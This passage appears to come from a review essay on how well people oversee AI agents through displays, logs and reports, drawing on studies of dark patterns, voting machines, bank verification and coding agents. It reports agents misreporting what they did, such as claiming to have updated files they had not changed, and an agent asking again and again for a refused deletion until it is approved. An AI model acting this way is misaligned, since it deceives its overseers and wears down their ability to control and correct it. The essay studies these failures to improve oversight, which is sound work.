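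Colour can suggest evidence that does not exist. A harness might put a green border around every final report from an agent that stopped without an error. The border would accurately show that the agent had finished, but a user who saw "the accounts check passes" inside it would probably assume that something had verified the claim.

Repeated requests, which UXP2 calls nagging, work differently because the user may understand each one perfectly. An agent refused permission to delete a folder can ask again after every step, and it needs only one approval to go ahead. In simulations, Kodathala and colleagues showed how effective this could be when a harness set no limit on requests.

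### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Dark patterns on the websites an agent visits can affect both the agent and the person watching it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. They tested six agents that operate web pages through buttons and forms. Four were general models connected to a browser, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two were products designed to operate a computer, OpenAI's Operator and Claude Computer Use. All six are now old, so their results don't reliably show how often current agents fail.

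All six agents resisted false deadlines, claims of scarcity and attempts to make the user feel guilty. This was often luck, since no agent recognised the manipulation in more than six of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o, for example, avoided an emotional appeal because it chose the first reasonably priced item.

Agents sometimes noticed a dark pattern and still went along with it. None of the four general models unticked a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 had noticed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noticed that a shop had added a duplicate item to the basket, but bought both. Operator and Claude Computer Use stopped at the pre-ticked box and asked the user.

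The researchers then recruited 22 people. Each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of its work. Participants could pause a recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip it to signal disagreement. They did not know the study was about dark patterns.

| Dark pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator | Operator in the earlier test |
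|---|---|---|---|
| Item added to the basket | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Bait and switch | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided it |
| Misleading claims about what others do | 100.0% | 90.9% | Avoided it |
| Preselected settings | 33.3% | 80.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Trick question | 45.5% | 81.8% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% | Stopped to ask |
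| Unnecessary registration | 40.0% | 25.0% | Stopped to ask |

*These are eight of the 16 patterns. In the other eight, supervised avoidance was 100% and Operator had avoided the pattern in the earlier test.*

People did better as supervisors on ten of the 16 patterns, equally well on four and worse on two. The paper counts 14 improvements, including the four ties, all at 100%. Each percentage comes from about 11 people, so the two declines could easily be due to chance.

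The gains do not show that the supervisors caught Operator's mistakes. Operator had already avoided 11 of the patterns in the earlier test, and supervised participants avoided each of those at least 90.9% of the time. Most of the failures came in the five tasks where Operator had stopped to ask, and where the result depended most on the person. Tang and colleagues observed that participants often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Ending the task avoided the dark pattern but left the task unfinished.

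Supervision also had drawbacks. In 66% of responses after supervised tasks, participants reported noticing no dark pattern, compared with 59% after tasks done alone. Participants tended to look only at the item Operator had chosen. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

The display contributed to this by putting Operator's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants described switching back and forth, often missing actions because the page changed quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why Operator had made a choice. Both panels could be accurate and still cause these problems, because a person reading one cannot watch the other. Nobody had designed the split screen to hide anything, and several agent products used the same arrangement.

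### File names in Claude Code

A dispute over Claude Code in early 2026 raised the same issue. According to Tessl, a software company, the program used to list each file the agent read, with the number of lines. After an update, it showed only a summary such as "Read 3 files", and users had to press a key to see more.

Some users had relied on the file names to stop the agent early. In a discussion on Hacker News, a chief technology officer explained that a file containing the word "payment" might belong to an unrelated part of a large business. Seeing the names in the first few seconds let the officer check that the agent was looking in the right place before leaving it to work. Another user asked what anyone could do with the number of files alone.

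Boris Cherny, of Anthropic's Claude Code team, replied that the original design dated from when the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds. It could now run for hours or days, and users had complained of too much output. The team had tried the shorter display internally for over a month. Cherny said most users preferred it, but acknowledged that "we missed the mark for a subset of our users." The team changed the program's "verbose" setting to show the file names without most of the other detail.

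*show file in collapsed read*, the page for an unofficial modification of Claude Code, explains that the program displayed the file names while the agent was working, then discarded them when it collapsed the entry. The modification puts up to three names on the same line as the summary, so including them would not have needed much room.

### Purpose or effect

Cherny gave an ordinary reason for the shorter display, and nothing in the dispute suggests that Anthropic wanted to mislead anyone. Whether the display was a dark pattern therefore depends on whether a dark pattern requires intent.

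Researchers have not settled whether a design must be intentional to count as a dark pattern. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) compares 19 definitions from research, law and regulators. Eight require the designer to have acted intentionally, and another eight do not mention the designer's role. Luguri and Strahilevitz require intent, defining dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly confuse users" or manipulate them. The 2019 definition from Mathur and colleagues depends on what the design does to users' decisions and whether the service benefits.

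Judging a design by its purpose separates manipulation from incompetence. Gray and colleagues call designs "anti-patterns" when they cause similar trouble merely because they are poor. The distinction matters for blame, and a company accused of manipulation over an honest mistake may become less willing to discuss its designs. But intent is hard to prove. A company could also adopt a misleading layout without intending to mislead, if it tested ten layouts and kept the one with the most approvals without anyone asking why it worked.

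Judging a display by its effect doesn't require access to the company's internal discussions. Users of Cursor, another coding tool, also stopped seeing file names. In the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, one user reported that a name appeared while the agent was reading and then vanished, leaving only the word "Read". The company's support staff treated this as a possible bug. For a user who needed the name, the effect was the same as if the company had hidden it on purpose.

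Gray and colleagues also ask whether a design that was not meant to trick anyone can become a dark pattern as technology changes. On the effect view, it can. A prompt that shows the first 80 characters of a command may be adequate while agents write short commands but start to mislead when they write long ones, even though the prompt hasn't changed.

US regulators have some room to act on either view. Built In's *How Much Can We Regulate Dark Patterns?* reports that designs are harder to prosecute when they manipulate without deceiving. But the law covers "unfair" practices as well as "deceptive" ones, and Strahilevitz considers "unfair" the more flexible term.

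Effect is a better standard than purpose for deciding whether to rely on a display, as it is for an agent's false reports. Purpose matters more to a regulator deciding on a penalty.

### When hiding detail is good design

Every usable display hides something, so judging displays by their effect meets the same objection as counting omissions in a report. Some users want theirs to hide more. *Focus is the Main Feature*, a blog post from August 2026, criticizes Claude Code for becoming bloated and its model for being too talkative. Mathur and colleagues make a similar allowance for shops, where several photographs of a product may persuade people to buy it without undermining their decision.

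The test for omissions, whether the missing fact would have changed the user's decision, helps here too. But a user can still open a collapsed detail, so the effort of reaching it also matters. A user gains from opening a collapsed list when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the list contains something that would change the decision, L is the loss this would prevent, and c is the cost of looking. Suppose one deletion list in 50 includes a file the user needs, and replacing that file takes an hour. Looking then saves 1.2 minutes on average. That justifies a click and five seconds of reading, but not a ten-minute search through a log.

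The user has to estimate p from what is on the screen, and "14 files" looks the same whether or not the list contains a mistake. A designer who hides both the file names and any sign of trouble therefore also hides the user's reason to look. Users also have to find out that the names are available before they can check them, which is why some Claude Code users asked for a message explaining how to bring the names back.

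By this test, the shorter display was good design for people who never acted on the file names, but in effect a dark pattern for those who did. Checking the details also took some people more effort than others. A blind user explained that a screen reader speaks every line in order, so a listener can't glance at the output or skip the extra text in a more detailed mode. That user had to choose between "no information" and "all information". The revised setting was meant to reduce the effort of checking.

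Under this test, low readership is also a weak reason to hide a detail. In a later post, Cherny said that Claude Code hid the model's thinking, the text it writes while working through a problem, "since most people don't look at it", and pointed to a setting that restores a summary. But one user in the earlier discussion had often read the thinking, seen that the model planned to check several things, and stepped in when it did not check them. A detail that few people read should at least stay easy to reach if it regularly changes what they do.

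Another approach is to shorten only the text that seldom affects a decision. Anthropic's Concise style, a Claude Code setting from August 2026, removes introductions and narration but keeps error reports, security warnings and confirmations of destructive actions in full. It would preserve a warning about deleting two invoices, but it is less clear whether it would preserve a statement that the agent had read only 175 of 221 files, because stopping early produces no error and destroys nothing.

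## Do people check what a screen tells them?

Making a detail easy to find protects only the people who look at it. The fourth premise of oversight by display is that the person looks and notices what is wrong. Researchers tested this premise long before AI agents existed by altering a ballot, a payment message or a bank's login page and counting how many people noticed the change.

A person can miss a change because they never look, or because they look and don't notice it. They can also notice it and carry on anyway. The share of people who stop an error is therefore a product of three proportions:

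share who act = (share who look) × (share of those who notice) × (share of those who then act)

Many studies report only the final share or merge two of the steps. This makes it hard to tell which remedy would help, because a remedy for one failure may do nothing for the others.

### Votes that changed on the screen

*The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines* (Everett, 2007) studied the review screen, which lists a voter's choices before they cast an electronic ballot. The ballot had 27 contests. In one experiment, the machine added or removed two or eight contests on the review screen. Of the 53 people who saw an altered screen, 17 (32%) noticed. In another, the machine changed one, two or eight of the voter's choices to a different candidate or to no choice, and 37 of 100 people noticed.

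Even these rates may be too high. Everett counted people as noticing the changes if they said so on a questionnaire that had just told them about the changes, so some may have claimed to notice changes they had only just learned about.

In the first experiment, 32% of participants noticed the changes, whether there were two or eight. This suggests that most of the others had hardly checked, because eight changes should have been much easier to catch than two for anyone who read the screen. In the second experiment, 95% of participants said they had checked their ballot somewhat or very carefully. People's accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable in the clickjacking experiments.

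A written list made the largest difference to whether participants noticed a change. Some chose their own candidates, while others received a list telling them how to vote, which they could compare with the screen. In the second experiment, 6 of the 33 people who chose freely noticed (18%), compared with 21 of the 35 who had a full list (60%). Everett warns that official tests of voting machines will overestimate how many voters notice errors, because testers usually vote from a list.

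### One wrong race on a printed ballot

Voters at many American polling places make their choices on the touch screen of a ballot-marking device, which then prints a paper ballot. The paper is the official record, so a manipulated machine could change votes by showing the right choices on the screen and printing different ones. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, by Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, describes a 2019 experiment in mock polling places at two Michigan libraries. The researchers recruited 241 people and altered one of the 13 races on every printed ballot. An observer recorded whether each person looked at the printout for at least two seconds.

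Of the 91 people who received no help, 36 looked at the ballot, seven correctly described the change in a survey, and six told a poll worker. If everyone who noticed had also looked, and everyone who complained had noticed, the three steps are:

36/91 × 7/36 × 6/7 = 6/91 = 6.6%

Most people did not look, but most of those who looked also failed to notice. The researchers then tried several kinds of help.

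| Help | People | Looked | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 7% |
| Sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 7% |
| Spoken reminder on arrival | 30 | 47% | 7% |
| Told after printing that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| Asked after printing whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| List of candidates, and told that the paper is the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
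| List of candidates, and asked whether they had reviewed each selection | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The sign failed partly because 11 of the 30 people never noticed it. The reminder on arrival came before there was anything to check. Telling people about the official record just after printing got nearly everyone to look, but only four of the 25 reported the error.

The list again helped most. Eight of the 34 people given a list did not follow it, and only one of those eight noticed the change, compared with 73% of those who voted exactly as directed. The groups are too small to show why the question worked so much better than the statement when people had a list. Bernhard and colleagues caution that people may have checked carefully because they were told to choose unfamiliar candidates. A list of a voter's own preferences might have a smaller effect.

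Some people did not check the paper because they trusted the screen. When a poll worker asked about the printout, one participant answered, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

### Whether people can check

A similar experiment appears to contradict these results. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, gave 108 people in the Houston area ballots of either five or 40 contests and altered either one contest or 40% of them. Only 25 people examined the printout, but 19 of them (76%) found at least one error. Spoken and written reminders raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%. The researchers conclude that voters can find errors and that the main problem is getting them to look.

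In the Michigan libraries, by contrast, only about 19% of the unaided voters who looked noticed the error. The difference is probably due to the list that everyone in the Houston experiment voted from and kept throughout. Some Houston voters also had many errors to find. When Bernhard and colleagues combined a list with a question, 18 of the roughly 20 people who looked reported the error. Both experiments suggest that people check well when they have something to compare the ballot with. Without a list, getting more people to look would probably help less than you would expect from the 76%.

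The 25 people who chose to look may also have been more careful than the other 83. *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022) describes a follow-up that avoids this problem by telling everyone to check the printout against their list. Kortum and colleagues counted four errors across 1,440 contests. This shows that most people can easily check a ballot against a list, but it doesn't give the share of alterations they caught, because the 1,440 include contests that nobody had altered.

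### Voters who noticed but doubted themselves

In the survey by Bernhard and colleagues, 44 people wrote that something on their ballot differed from what they had chosen. Five of them added that they might have made a mistake. One did not remember voting for a member of Congress, but thought "I very well may have". Three participants were unsure what to do about a wrong printout in a real election.

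Such doubts matter because officials learn of a faulty machine mainly from voters' complaints. Suppose the margin of victory is m, as a share of all votes. An attacker has to switch at least m/2 of the ballots to change the winner. If voters catch and correct a share d of the altered ballots, the attacker has to alter more to make up for them, and the share of all voters who complain is at least:

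m × d / (2 × (1 − d))

If the margin were 0.5%, fewer than one voter in 5,000 would complain at the unaided rate of 6.6%, and officials could easily dismiss those complaints as ordinary confusion. At the highest rate in the experiment, 86%, one voter in 67 would complain.

### Defending a choice nobody made

People can miss a change to their own choice even while examining it closely. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but in some trials used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People caught about 13% of these swaps immediately, and about a quarter when counting swaps they later said they had suspected.

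The others explained a choice they had not made, and some pointed to features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. The participants were holding the photograph as they talked about it, so a failure to look at it cannot explain the result.

A reason that sounds convincing is therefore poor evidence that somebody has checked. If a harness made users type a reason before approving a deletion, a user might write a sensible one for deleting the wrong invoices. But a preference between two strangers' faces is weak, and people may remember decisions about their own money or files better.

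### Account numbers in a payment message

Some banks send customers a text message with the amount, the destination account and a code. The customer is supposed to check the details before typing the code into the bank's website. If malicious software on the customer's computer has changed the destination, the message will show the wrong account.

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested this kind of protection. iTnews' *Web banking risk down to human error* reports that participants played customers of a simulated bank and made several payments. 21% of the attacks succeeded when the researchers changed at least half the digits in the account number, and 61% succeeded when they changed only one digit out of eight.

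Participants had to open the message to get the code, but they could copy the code without reading the account number. Anyone who skipped the number would miss both kinds of change, so if people skipped it equally often in both cases, at most 21% did so. At least 40 of the 61 percentage points must then come from people who read some or all of the number but did not notice one wrong digit.

The 21% is the better guide to real theft, because a thief would rarely control an account whose number was only one digit different from the intended one. Small differences may matter more in an agent's work, because a file name with one wrong digit can easily belong to another real invoice.

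*Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) proposed having software make the comparison. The customer photographs the payment page, and a program on the phone reads the picture and compares it with the bank's message. Twelve people tested the photographing and reading step 60 times in total, and the phone read the details correctly 49 times (82%). After a failed reading, the customer would have to take another picture but would still not have to compare digits.

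### Missing security signs in browsers

Browser studies test whether people notice that something is missing from the screen. In *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006), 22 people judged which of 20 websites were fraudulent. About 23% of them did not look at the address bar, status bar or security indicators, and the paper links this to wrong choices 40% of the time. Some of the fake sites fooled even the most sophisticated participants. Unlike a customer paying a bill, the participants knew they were looking for fakes.

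In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 customers of one bank to do routine tasks on its website, such as looking up the date of their last statement, and hid the purpose of the experiment from them. Some used their own accounts and others played a role with a test account. Over three successive logins, the researchers removed the browser's signs of an encrypted connection, then removed the picture that customers choose to recognise the bank's real site, and finally replaced the password page with a full-page security warning.

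| Change | Entered the password, playing a role | Entered the password, own account |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption signs removed | 36 of 36 | 27 of 27 |
| Personal picture also removed | 35 of 35 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 22 of 35 | 8 of 22 |

*The totals fall because the researchers excluded people whose behaviour they could not confirm.*

The first two rows combine all three failures. Some customers may not have looked for the picture. Others may have seen that it was missing and accepted the explanation shown in its place, that the bank was upgrading the feature. The warning page is easier to interpret, because nobody could reach the password box without getting past it. The 30 people who entered their password anyway were shown the warning and did not act on it. One of them explained that the page seemed safe because the familiar picture had then appeared.

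People in the phone experiment by Bianchi and colleagues made much better use of a personal picture than the bank's customers did, but they knew their task was to judge whether the app was genuine. The customers were trying to get something else done, as an agent's user usually is.

People using their own accounts were more careful overall than those playing a role, so experiments with invented accounts and candidates may understate how well people check when they have something to lose. Telling role-players that their character cared about security did not make them safer. *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images* later also found that how well the images worked did not depend on this kind of priming, on how much participants were paid, or on how used to the images they were.

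### Remedies for each failure

Reminders can get people to look, but their timing matters. The successful ones came after voters had the printout but before they handed it in. Reminders also take time. In experiments by Bernhard and colleagues, people given instructions or a list spent an average of 83 seconds between printing and submitting their ballot, compared with 50 seconds for people without help. A record alone is not enough. Herrnson, Niemi and colleagues found in *The Importance of Usability Testing of Voting Systems* that voters largely ignored a paper trail.

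People are more likely to notice a difference when they have a reference to compare against, such as a list when checking a ballot. Larger or more prominent differences are also easier to notice. Among the unaided voters in Michigan, 14% noticed a change to one of the five most prominent races, such as governor, about twice the overall rate. Software that makes the comparison helps with both looking and noticing, since the person only has to read the result.

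The person can still ignore that result, just as many bank customers ignored the full-page warning. To get more people to act, Bernhard and colleagues recommend warning voters that machines can malfunction and telling them they can correct a wrong printout. They also advise officials to take complaints seriously even when voters blame themselves. The researchers did not test these measures, so there is less evidence for them than for reminders and lists. A system can also refuse to continue after a mismatch, but then nobody can overrule a false alarm.

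### From voters to the users of agents

A voter usually knows whom they chose, but a user who asks an agent to delete duplicate invoices doesn't know which files are duplicates. A wrong file name among the reported deletions may therefore look no different from the right ones. In Everett's experiments, only 12% to 18% of people without a list caught changes to choices they had made minutes earlier. A user checking unfamiliar actions without help would probably do worse.

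The comparison with voters is closer when the user specified the detail being checked. Someone who told an agent to pay Hale Ltd £400 can check the name and amount against their own request, much as a voter can check the candidate shown against their choice. It is harder for the user to tell whether the agent ran the accounts check, because they have no memory of the work to compare with the report.

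People also vote rarely, but they may read an agent's reports several times a day. If most reports contain no serious error, a user has less and less reason to check the next one. None of the ballot experiments could measure this effect, because each participant used the altered machine only once. The study of security pictures found no effect of habituation, but it tested a picture on a login page rather than a long account of finished work.

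An agent's user has some advantages as well. A voter gets one look before the ballot goes into the box, whereas the user can come back to the folder the next day. If an agent makes the same kind of error in every task and the user has a 20% chance of catching it each time, the chance of catching it at least once in ten tasks is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

This assumes that each check is independent of the others, which is optimistic. A user who never opens the list of deleted files will miss the error all ten times. Repeated checking also works only for errors that recur, and the user may find them after the agent has deleted something important.

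The greater advantage is that the user can have software do the check. In a secret ballot, only the voter knows what the paper should show, but other programs can read an agent's files and logs. A diff can therefore give the user the reference they lacked by marking deleted invoices that have no remaining copy. The program also doesn't get tired or skip lines.

The user may still fail to act on what the program finds. Like the voters who thought they had pressed the wrong button, a user who learns that two invoices are missing may assume they moved the files themselves. A log showing which program deleted each file, and when, would give them reason to suspect the agent.

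## Do people notice when an agent's work or account is wrong?

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with AI agents, but they usually plant the fault in the agent's work rather than in its report, so the results apply only indirectly to false reports.

### Hidden defects in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, the code had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code had a defect but passed the check.

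Participants had to pass the check before moving on, but the instructions warned them that it covered only basic functions. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

One task was to add up what each member of a club owed. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the mistake.

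Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate varied widely by defect. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling error that merged back-to-back classes into one. A different set of six defects might therefore have given a very different overall rate.

### Where the checking failed

Participants did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far their checking got.

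| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a hidden defect | 71 | |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

*Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.*

Most of the Michigan voters who looked at their ballot failed to notice the altered race, whereas these programmers usually recognised a defect once the evidence was in front of them. More of the programmers failed earlier, when deciding what to examine. In 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One participant ran the test cases and the required check and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another realised that the supplied example didn't test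 whether the code ignored capital letters, tested that, and found the defect.

The same difference would matter to someone reading an action log. A user who sees eight calls without an error in the invoice agent's log has made only a general check, and could miss that no call ran the accounts check unless they looked for it.

### Confidence, time and skill

People who missed a defect rarely suspected it. In the 43 tasks where participants missed a defect and rated their confidence, 34 of the ratings (79%) were 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was less than 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect. Asking users whether they are sure would therefore do little to identify cases that need a second look. Eye movements and heart measurements were not reliable signs of a missed defect either.

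Time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether participants caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of this difference may be time spent repairing the code, so it doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped.

More skilled programmers resolved silent defects more often. Beginners did so in 17% of tasks (2 of 12), intermediate programmers in 39%, and advanced programmers in 57% (8 of 14), though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

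This pattern gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' worry that long use of automation erodes the skills people need to oversee it. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 AI users, one of whom said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote everything. But the experiment compared people with different skills at one moment and did not follow anyone as their skills declined.

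Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first half and 18 of 35 in the second. They checked about as often in the second half, but chose more relevant things to check and were better at recognising a defect. Between the halves, the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions performed. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, began to suspect "a trap in the questions". This feedback may have helped participants improve, as may practice, but users outside an experiment are seldom told which errors they missed.

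### After a visible failure

A failure that people can see might make them check the next task more carefully. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between. The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from only six, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

The drop to 9% fits the idea that a failure makes people careful and a single success relaxes them again. But participants who met the hidden defect before the visible failure in each half fixed about 40% of the hidden defects. If the extra care had only worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level. Either a correct result makes people less careful than they were at the start, or chance and differences between the groups explain part of the drop. The gap remained after the researchers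 adjusted for task difficulty, but six people are too few to settle the question.

### How developers check agents at work

In interviews about their ordinary work, developers describe relying on the kind of evidence that misled people in this experiment. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent as it worked, and when they reviewed the result they used several shortcuts:

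- They took the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasoning or its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the programming language or library.

Relying on tests failed in the tasks with hidden defects. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports drift towards the plan as the work departs from it, so relying on the plan is also risky. A developer may find that the report and the plan agree even though neither matches the work.

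One developer skimmed the agent's work alongside its explanations to check that "it did the right thing based on what it said". This could catch an action that contradicts the explanation, but it is less likely to catch a missing action, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

Not every developer took these shortcuts. One read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that person to know how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on demonstrations that nobody would use for real work. Several broke large jobs into small pieces, which made a quick look more reasonable. The same habits may be riskier with newer agents, because a quick look covers much less of a job that has run for hours.

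Attention also seems to fall as a task goes on. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers concentrated most while the agent was planning. Two looked away from the laptop while the agent worked, and at the end they mainly checked whether the spreadsheet was right.

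Afterwards, none of the four people could say how many functions the script contained. This is weak evidence of poor oversight, since a person can judge a spreadsheet without counting functions. Only two understood what the first function did, which is more worrying. With four people and one task, the study can suggest a pattern but can't show how common it is.

People without programming experience may have similar trouble. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people new to agents use two commercial products to plan holidays, make slides and budget money. One of the five main barriers they found was that the agents communicated an overwhelming amount.

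### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users also appear to pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts, and suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The 97% approval rate alone can't show whether people notice when something is wrong. If one prompt in 100 asks for something the user should refuse, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. A refusal doesn't prove that the user spotted a danger either, because they may have changed their mind about the task. The 39% for plans has the same weakness, since people can reject a safe plan because they want a different design.

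The rate also leaves out actions for which users no longer see a prompt. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Some of the least attentive approvals may therefore be missing from the 97%.

Researchers need prompts with a known right answer to measure attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

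The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but part of the drop could also be a difference between people, if the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who read them least.

Testers in an artificial environment had less to lose than someone working on their own files, and people using their own bank accounts were more careful than those playing a role. Anthropic also published the study to support making the automated check its default. Even so, 13.6% is a low catch rate for a command that testers could see just by reading the prompt, without opening a log or comparing two accounts of the agent's work.

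Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so differences in their work could explain some of this gap.

Changing how people supervise an agent may help even if they don't get better at correcting its mistakes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, found that the choice of strategy affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. If this holds generally, designers may gain more by preventing bad actions than by relying on users to correct them.

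### False reports that users did notice

Some users catch false reports and complain about them. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used an AI model to find descriptions of agents handling tasks in ways the user did not expect. The model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the failures into 23 categories.

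Four categories of misrepresentation made up 17.3% of the failures. The largest, "execution misrepresentation", accounted for 679 failures, or 10.3% of the total. It covers agents that misreport whether, how or in what order they did something. In one case, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that one had not changed. The other three categories cover false statements about the state of files and programs, the agent's own tools, and the sources it cites.

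These percentages don't show how often agents misreport their work. People choose what to post, and a user who believes a false report has no reason to post about it. The model also missed about a third of the failures in a sample the researchers labelled by hand, although most of those it flagged were real.

Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced agent users. How often a category appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it. Users' memories were also unreliable. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure when the researchers asked for an example before showing any scenarios.

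The participants read short scenarios and rated each failure on how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories. Execution misrepresentation was among the categories they considered both serious and hard to notice.

These ratings are opinions about how easy failures are to notice, not a test of whether people notice them. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. This is partly to be expected, because someone who had missed a failure would usually say they had never experienced it.

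Participants often responded sensibly to misrepresentation by checking the agent's work themselves, but they started only after they had caught the agent once.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured how many people notice the mismatch when given an agent's false report and a true log of its actions. Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents wrote misleading reports, but not whether readers believed them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an AI model in place of a human reader.

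Several studies come close to testing whether people notice when an agent's summary differs from what it did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people judged right and wrong results and could consult a record of the agent's actions. In *HANSEL* (2026), 14 people judged four correct and four wrong answers from an agent that searched the web. The errors in both studies were in the agent's results.

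*RogueAI* (2026) studied a game in which players questioned AI characters to work out which one was deceiving them. Players chose correctly in 235 of 415 sessions (56.6%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Asking more questions did not clearly help. The players had to judge from conversation alone, whereas an agent's user may have a log that contradicts the agent's report.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided what an assistant could do in a series of 18 actions, seven of which went too far. They then reviewed an accurate list of the actions that had run and marked each as fine, unwanted or uncertain. They were judging whether they approved of the actions, not whether a report had described them correctly.

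Results on how often people notice faulty code could underestimate or overestimate how often they notice false reports. A false report can be easier to check because it contains a specific claim. Someone who reads "the accounts check passes" can search the log for that check, whereas the programmers had to think of the refund problem themselves. But after reading that sentence, they may see no need to open the log.

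An experiment could separate these effects by making the same log available to everyone and giving some people a false report, some an accurate one and some no report. The misleading reports that Smyth and colleagues collected and the logs behind them would provide realistic material.

### An illustrative estimate

A simple calculation shows how quickly the chance of catching a false report could fall. Suppose a person opens the log in one case out of five and, when they do, notices a mismatch 40% of the time:

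0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

They would catch 8% of the false reports. This figure is only an illustration. The 40% is close to the share of hidden defects that the programmers fixed, but that was a different task, and the one in five is an assumption.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If people opened the log 5% to 50% of the time and noticed 20% to 80% of the mismatches in the logs they opened, they would catch between 1% and 40% of all mismatches. With the original figures, the catch rate would rise to 40% if people opened every log, but only to 20% if they instead noticed every mismatch in the logs they already open.

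The calculation also covers only whether people notice a problem, not whether they act on it. If those who noticed acted as often as the programmers who recognised a defect fixed it (26 of 30), the 8% would fall to about 7%.

The overall rate at which people open logs may also be the wrong figure to use, because people may open them least often when they most need to. One of the AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they did not go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". A false report that everything passed removes that reason to look.

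## Which displays help people catch a mismatch

A display can help by giving people a reason to look at the record of an agent's work, or by making an error easier to see once they look. In the few experiments on such displays, people mostly judged whether an agent's answer was right, which is similar to, but not the same as, judging whether its report is true.

### Three studies of one agent

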